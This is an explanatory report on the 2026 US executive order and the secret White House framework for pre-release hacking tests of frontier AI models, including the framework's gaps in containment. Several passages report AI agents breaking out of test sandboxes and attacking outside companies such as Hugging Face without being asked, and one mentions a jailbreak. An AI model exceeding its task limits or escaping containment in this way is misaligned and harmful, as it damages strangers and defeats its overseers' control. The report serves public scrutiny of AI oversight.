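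The 30 days in the order come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", so the government would normally get access first, the partners second and the public last. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, though SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) gives it as the minimum. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut as a compromise between officials concerned with national security and those opposed to regulation.

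Because the access period depends on a planned release, the order does not provide for access to a model that its developer intends to keep for itself. OpenAI's research model, which led the attack on Hugging Face, was such a model.

### How voluntary the scheme is

Section 3 ends by barring anyone from using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats this and contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach".

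The bar limits only what officials can do under that section. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its other powers. Officials used one of those powers within weeks. In June, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on the models' security before they returned (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

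Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that this amounts to a system of "soft compliance". She thinks a company can't really refuse once the White House has decided that its model is a security risk. But an official told CNBC that taking part is voluntary and that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

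The official's description fits the text of the order, but Ji's is a better guide to how a large developer is likely to behave. A large developer that declined to submit a model in August would have known what had happened to Anthropic in June. A smaller company, whose models had never attracted the government's attention, would have had much less reason to take part.

### Completion by the deadline

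The 60 days ended on Saturday 1 August. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry about the next steps were under way (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). An official also confirmed the completion to CBS News but gave no details of the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Neither outlet named the official, but this was the White House's own position, given for publication.

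Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. The official said the administration was now talking to "many more" companies than those three.

The classified tests were due on the same day, but it is less clear whether they were ready. The official's quoted sentence covers only the voluntary framework. Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026) took the statement to mean that the testing details were finished too.

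Forlini called the document that companies saw on the Tuesday a "current draft" and could not tell whether it was final. Five people had told The Information that it was the completed version. Both accounts could be true if officials had finished the text but expected to revise it. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that some people familiar with the meeting described the document that way to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

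### The meeting

The Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Sean Cairncross, hosted the meeting, according to one of The Information's sources. Four sources told Reuters beforehand that staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would attend. Later reports added Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and 高 puts the total at more than ten.

No public account names the officials who spoke for the government. 高 reports that Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick jointly lead the work and that the White House has put no single department in charge. That doesn't mean any of them attended, and Axios' sources described the talks as staff-level.

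More senior people had met the week before, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saw Bessent, Lutnick and Trump. Nvidia is a major American developer of open-weight models, which the framework turned out to exempt. The timing is not evidence that Huang obtained the exemption, though it has prompted speculation.

The White House declined to comment to Axios on the framework, so reports of the discussion rest on anonymous sources. Reuters' sources expected the discussion to focus on how the government would measure hacking ability. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), officials went through the framework and encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Testing a late version shows more accurately what users will get, but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems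 the government finds.

Two sources told Mitchell that some companies felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials also told the companies about plans for a public event later in August to promote the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) notes the irony, since the officials had just said that the text would stay private.

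Reports differ on whether the companies agreed to anything. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported two days after the meeting that the attendees had accepted the proposed arrangement. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the White House announced no agreements. The companies may have raised no objection but not committed to submitting any particular model.

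Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE that the expected framework could be "an important step". He was endorsing a framework with "defined criteria, timelines", but people who saw the actual text found some of its main terms undefined.

### What people briefed on the framework say it contains

Axios' sources said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. Under the order, by contrast, the only test is hacking ability. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The classified threshold may define these terms more precisely, but a company that hasn't seen it can't work out whether its next model is covered.

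The sources also said that officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. To protect the models, the government would store them in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of access. Developers have good reason to want these protections, because a collection of unreleased models that are good at hacking would be valuable to spies. The Congressional Research Service had already warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

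These measures protect the model from outsiders, but none of the reported terms would keep the model from harming them, for instance by requiring testers to check that the sandbox is closed. The unpublished text may contain such a rule. The break-ins show why it matters who checks the sandbox.

*White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (Channel Insider, 2026) reports that the tests examine whether a model can find software flaws or support sophisticated cyberattacks. These tests measure ability, so a model's score doesn't show whether it will respect the limits of its task. Even a model with a modest score could exceed those limits and attack a stranger's website, as Irregular says most advanced models could have done. There is no public sign that the government tests for this risk.

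### The exemption for open models

The framework does not cover open-weight models, and Axios' sources said the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after release. Officials told companies at the meeting that the framework might cover open models later, according to Mitchell's sources.

One argument for the exemption is that the strongest open models come from China. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models from the Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A source in the same article said the framework depends on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government.

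This explains why the framework can't reach Chinese developers, but not why it leaves out American developers of open models. Nvidia could submit an open model before release as easily as OpenAI could submit a closed one. Testing before release would arguably be more useful for an open model, because a developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

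### What is secret, and why

The government has classified some parts of the scheme and simply not published others.

| Part of the scheme | Status | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking tests | Classified under the order | Their general subject |
| The threshold for a covered model | Classified, according to Axios | The NSA director's role in deciding it |
| The framework's terms | Unclassified but unpublished | What anonymous sources have described |
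| The trusted partners | No published list | Their intended role in protecting infrastructure |
| Participating developers and test results | Unpublished | The names of some companies at the meeting |

The White House official defended this on 3 August, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, three sources told Axios that there was no plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Mitchell writes that defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the likelihood that the document will change.

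Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions and the threshold could train a model to score just below it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none "to hide how the program works". That distinction is reasonable, since publishing the rules on storage, confidentiality and the choice of partners would not help anyone cheat on the tests. Expected changes are also a weak reason for secrecy, since governments regularly revise published rules.

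Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to making the rules for such an important technology both secret and voluntary, and called the decision "baffling". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wrote that outsiders would not learn the evaluation criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result, among other things. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the government caught a dangerous model or passed one by mistake.

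Secrecy could also reduce participation. Semafor reported concern in the industry that unbriefed companies would stay out because they knew too little about the process. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large developers, who have read the rules. Knowing the rules does help a company that is planning a release, though Axios' sources thought many companies with less advanced models would fall outside the framework anyway.

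Government testing outside the framework has also become less public. On 10 June, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop releasing public reports on its evaluations of advanced models. CAISI could continue testing but would share its results only with other parts of the government. When The Wall Street Journal asked about CAISI's position, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies contribute to Trump's AI agenda. Her answer, quoted in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, doesn't address why the public should no longer see the findings.

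### Attempts to get the text

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy of the framework under the Freedom of Information Act within a day of the meeting. Hammond told Mitchell that final decisions of this kind are public records and that the agencies involved could not claim executive privilege, the president's right to withhold some internal communications.

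Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarianism, followed on 7 August with requests to the Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the complete text within 20 working days. The group then sued all four bodies. According to its court filing of 1 September (Protect Democracy, 2026), it had also asked them to handle the requests urgently.

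On 9 September, 28 organisations from the left and right sent Trump a letter asking for the framework to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In the letter, the groups welcome the administration's efforts on AI but object to the confidential process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the text.

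### The request about British testers

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until a US review, which may indicate how the government wants early access to work. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies immediately responded to Reuters.

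The request is consistent with the order, under which the US government sees a model before any other trusted partner. In August it had been unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. But it is not known whether officials made the request under the framework or separately. It is also unclear whether the request was related to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, which the Financial Times had reported about two weeks earlier.

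If AISI receives models later, for whatever reason, the public may learn less about them before release. AISI published a detailed account of its own failed test within a week of discovering it, while the American framework has no known arrangement for publishing anything.

### The position by December 2026

The framework does not appear to have become public by early December. The government has apparently not published test results or a list of participating developers, and there is no public record of the event officials had planned for August. Some developers may have submitted models privately, since the scheme doesn't require anyone to announce it.

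Outside proposals have focused on gaps in the scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published on 9 October 2026, proposes strengthening the order so that people can rely on verifiable evidence about AI systems rather than having to trust the institutions behind them.

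## Whether the break-ins explain the framework's focus on hacking

Officials finished the framework by 1 August, 11 days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack and two days after Anthropic reported its first three cases. The dates rule out the break-ins as the cause of the hacking tests, although readers could easily conclude otherwise because many news reports put these events side by side. The break-ins may have influenced details that are still secret.

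### What the news reports claimed

Most of the early August coverage claimed only that the framework came after the break-ins. Rozen's Reuters report of 3 August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), said that the administration had finished the tests "days after" the two companies' disclosures and that Trump had ordered the tests in June. An updated version, *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Reuters, 2026), used the same phrase about the planned meeting. Stanciuc's report for The Next Web on 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), placed the framework's completion "weeks after rogue agents broke into real companies", then traced the framework to the order of 2 June.

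Some coverage suggested a closer connection. On 3 August Rozen linked the tests to growing scrutiny of AI-assisted cyberattacks in general. On 4 August Reuters wrote that the meeting "follows" the disclosures and that the hacks had raised lawmakers' concerns about such attacks. The German news channel ntv's *US-Regierung plant nach KI-Hackerangriffen freiwillige Sicherheitstests* (2026) went furthest. Its headline translates as "US government plans voluntary safety tests after AI hacking attacks", which suggests that the planning started after the attacks, when in fact it had just ended.

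In a story republished by ChinaTechNews as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), Bloomberg wrote that the disclosures were "adding urgency to the effort", a government initiative on AI security. It also wrote that the initiative had "accelerated in April", after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in software.

Another wire report, ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), says that the June order "was triggered by concerns over Anthropic's Mythos model" and doesn't mention the break-ins.

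### From the Mythos warning to the order

Anthropic at first refused to release Mythos to the public, giving access only to selected users, because the model could expose weaknesses in the systems of banks, governments and hospitals. An early version, Mythos Preview, solved the most tasks of any model in the ExploitGym tests published in May.

The White House reacted within weeks. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which would also host the August meeting, met once with technology and security companies and once with trade groups to discuss the security concerns that Mythos and other advanced models raised. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The next day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)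 called Mythos "the first model to trigger panic" and said the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

The order of 2 June took a different form from the Pentagon plan, but its design suits the concern about Mythos. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a government will want to measure that ability before the model is widely available, and to give operators of important systems access first so they can repair the flaws. The order provides for both, through hacking tests and early access for trusted partners. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos had worked in much the same way.

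Trump signed the order seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in at Hugging Face had not happened yet, so it cannot have influenced the order, and Anthropic didn't yet know about its own cases. OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet in late May, and someone may conceivably have told the government, but there is no evidence of this. The reports that explain the order all cite Mythos.

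The framework's content also points to the earlier concern. People worried about what a human attacker could do with Mythos, while the July cases were alarming because models attacked strangers without anyone asking them to. A government responding mainly to the July cases would have had good reason to look at how developers contain their models and whether the models respect limits, but the publicly known terms deal with neither.

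What officials reportedly told the companies also fits this explanation. According to a New York Times report carried by The Inquirer (2026) on 16 August, the administration told executives that the government would review new models to make sure that nobody could use them to make biological weapons or break into classified American systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. All three are forms of misuse by people. If the report is right, the review also goes beyond hacking, so "focus on hacking" describes the June order better than the review that companies heard about in August.

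### The June restrictions

The government had acted on the same concern twice in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including that of its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Five Democratic senators gave these details in a 3 August letter to the administration, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published.

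The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. The senators write that it was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. After private negotiations, the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. ntv's *US-Regierung lässt Zugang zu ChatGPT-Version einschränken* (2026) covered this under the heading "Angst vor Cyberattacken" (fear of cyberattacks). OpenAI stressed that the limits were temporary.

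Officials were therefore restricting models over their potential for cyberattacks nearly three weeks before Hugging Face reported the break-in. The restrictions would not have prevented that attack, because they controlled who outside the companies could use the models, and GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests.

The June episode may also explain more of the framework's form than the break-ins do. By 18 June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) was describing a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Both companies wanted the framework to make the process more consistent, according to the Bloomberg story. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, partly in response to the industry's complaints, proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a large say. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory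 Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. It was unclear whether his proposal would be part of the work on the order.

### What the break-ins may have changed

The case for some influence rests on the timing of the companies' contacts with officials. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent in their edits to the draft in late July. Sam Altman visited the White House in the same period, partly to discuss the details of the tests, a company spokesperson told Rozen. OpenAI had just admitted that its models had broken into another company, so someone probably raised the subject.

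The attack drew attention elsewhere in the government. Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, told a conference that "our world kind of unequivocally changed" that week, MeriTalk reported. But FedRAMP has no known role in the framework. The White House had said little in public by 4 August except that officials were monitoring the OpenAI case, according to Reuters.

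Bloomberg's claim of added urgency is plausible, but the timetable provides no evidence for it. On 2 June, the order set a deadline of 1 August, which officials would have had to meet even if no model had broken into anything. The news may still have led them to work harder or pay more attention to containment.

Publishing the framework might not settle the question either. A rule about secure testing could have been in the text since June, or an official could have added it on 25 July. Finding out which would require comparing drafts from before and after OpenAI's disclosure. Protect Democracy requested the complete text, which would not necessarily include those drafts.

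Officials' later actions suggest, though only weakly, that their priorities had not changed much. On 12 August, WIRED reported that the White House planned to extend the framework to open-weight models once they reached the level of the best closed ones. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, links this plan to open models catching up. AISI had found them four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The change would extend the review to more models but not address how developers contain them. In September, Trump dismissed warnings about the growing dangers of AI and stressed American leadership in the technology, according to Deutschlandfunk's *US-Präsident Trump weist Sicherheitsbedenken zu Künstlicher Intelligenz zurück* (2026).

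### The response in Congress

The break-ins had a much clearer effect on Congress, where members began demanding answers within days.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat | A hearing on the OpenAI case |
| 31 July | Representatives Andy Ogles (Republican) and Delia Ramirez (Democrat), who lead the House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing from OpenAI |
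| 3 August | Senators Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly, all Democrats | A public framework based in law, and the administration's answers to nine questions within 30 days |
| 10 August | 29 House Democrats, led by Casar and Doris Matsui | OpenAI's logs, and answers to 23 questions by 24 August |
| 10 August | More than 20 House members, led by Casar | Similar information from Anthropic |
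| 10 August | House Democrats | Hearings, arranged by Speaker Mike Johnson, with the companies' chief executives under oath |

Ogles and Ramirez sent the only bipartisan letter in the table. In the letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they worry that the models overcame OpenAI's controls and that the company seemingly failed to notice in real time. They also raise the concern that safeguards stopped Hugging Face from using commercial models to investigate.

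The senators' letter is the source of the much-quoted criticism that the administration's approach is "ad hoc and unpredictable". The senators were mainly objecting to the June restrictions, and they cite the OpenAI case near the beginning as proof that the government "cannot be passive". Defense One's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) summarises the letter as lawmakers blasting an "ad-hoc" AI strategy, which, under that headline, makes it look like a complaint about the response to the break-ins. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* summarises their view that the administration swings between doing too little and overstepping.

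None of the senators' nine questions concerns how developers contain models during tests. The senators ask about the standards and legal powers behind restrictions, which agencies decide, whether independent experts can take part, and how a company can appeal. They want Congress and the administration to create a permanent framework in law. Such complaints also predate the news about the break-ins. On 10 July, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) of "far too much confusion" in the White House's vetting of models.

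The senators also argue that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. Part of their evidence is that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension, but many other things can move a share price. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that the models' main attractions are their low cost and the freedom to adapt them, but agreed that the administration's unpredictability makes the problem worse.

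The House Democrats concentrated on the break-ins themselves. In their letter to OpenAI, which Representative Casar's office (2026) published, they asked when each stage of the attack happened, how OpenAI monitored the agents, and how often internal models had exceeded their permissions in the past year. They also asked OpenAI to reconcile its statement that the research model was never intended for release with reports that the company was about to show the White House its most powerful model. They wanted to know whether the two models belonged to the same family and shared the abilities that made the attack possible.

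Common Dreams reported that the House Democrats' letter to Johnson called the cases a possible "canary in the coal mine" for worse problems if models keep advancing without regulation. The call for the chief executives to testify under oath was part of the same campaign, according to *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Both companies replied, but on 2 September Representative Casar's office (2026) said that neither had been transparent enough. Casar sent OpenAI a follow-up that listed open questions, including what had happened to the credentials and data the models took, and set a new deadline of 15 September. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August had already answered many of the questions about timing and what each model did, but it did not include the full logs.

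Some members proposed more than disclosure. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development, and quoted their past promises to stop if their safety measures fell behind. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a covered system.

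A kill switch would have done little in these cases, because the companies could already stop their agents but noticed the problem too late. The questions from Ogles and Ramirez about detection are more relevant to what went wrong.

The administration said little in reply to its critics. None of the offices that the senators addressed responded immediately to CyberScoop. Later in August, a White House official said that the administration "continues to work with industry stakeholders on the implementation of the framework", according to KQ2, a Missouri television station. KQ2 also reported that some people in Washington were arguing that detailed rules could soon be out of date because the technology changes so fast. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the rules flexible, but it doesn't address the senators' complaint that nobody outside knows what the rules are.

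### Whether the framework would have prevented the break-ins

If the framework had been in force since January, it would probably have missed the models that did the most damage at Hugging Face. The order does not cover models that a developer keeps for internal use, such as the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so any review of it would have ended. The two models that misbehaved in AISI's test were also in use outside their companies by then.

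A review would also have come too late in the January case. Officials want to see near-final versions, so they would have tested Opus 4.6 only after a part-trained version of it had broken into an outsider's machine. Anthropic has not given the dates of the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 runs, so it is unclear whether a review would have come before them.

Even a well-timed review would have measured how well Mythos 5 could hack, not whether it would persuade itself that the internet was fake.

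A better argument for the framework is that a developer needs to know how well a model can hack to decide how strong its sandbox must be. OpenAI put an ordinary software store between its agents and the internet. That might be adequate for a model that can only use known flaws, but it is a poor barrier against one that can find new ones. A reliable measurement would show the developer when a model had gained that ability.

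OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how a judgement about ability can lead directly to tighter containment before release. On 7 August the company announced that Astra might be its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security standards, the Center for AI Safety reports.

But OpenAI made that judgement itself, while the model was still internal. A government result that arrives up to 30 days before release comes after months of training and testing, when most opportunities for a break-in have passed. It would be more useful for protecting later internal use of the model and planning tests of its successor. To guide containment from the start, measurements would have to begin much earlier and include models the developer never intends to sell.

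Developers also have to act on what they learn. The ExploitGym results published in May had already shown that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could turn flaws in real software into working attacks. In their August letter, the House Democrats write that in February OpenAI released a model it had rated as high risk for cybersecurity without certain safeguards against misalignment that its rules prescribed. OpenAI's reason was that the model couldn't act independently over long periods, although the company had admitted that month that it lacked robust tests of that ability. In Anthropic's cases, knowing more about the models' skill would not have led anyone to close the internet connection, because nobody knew it was open.

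Early access for trusted partners might have helped some victims find the kind of flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited, but under the order, that access is mainly for critical infrastructure. The small company whose name matched an exercise and the maintainers of the GitHub project probably would not have gotten it.
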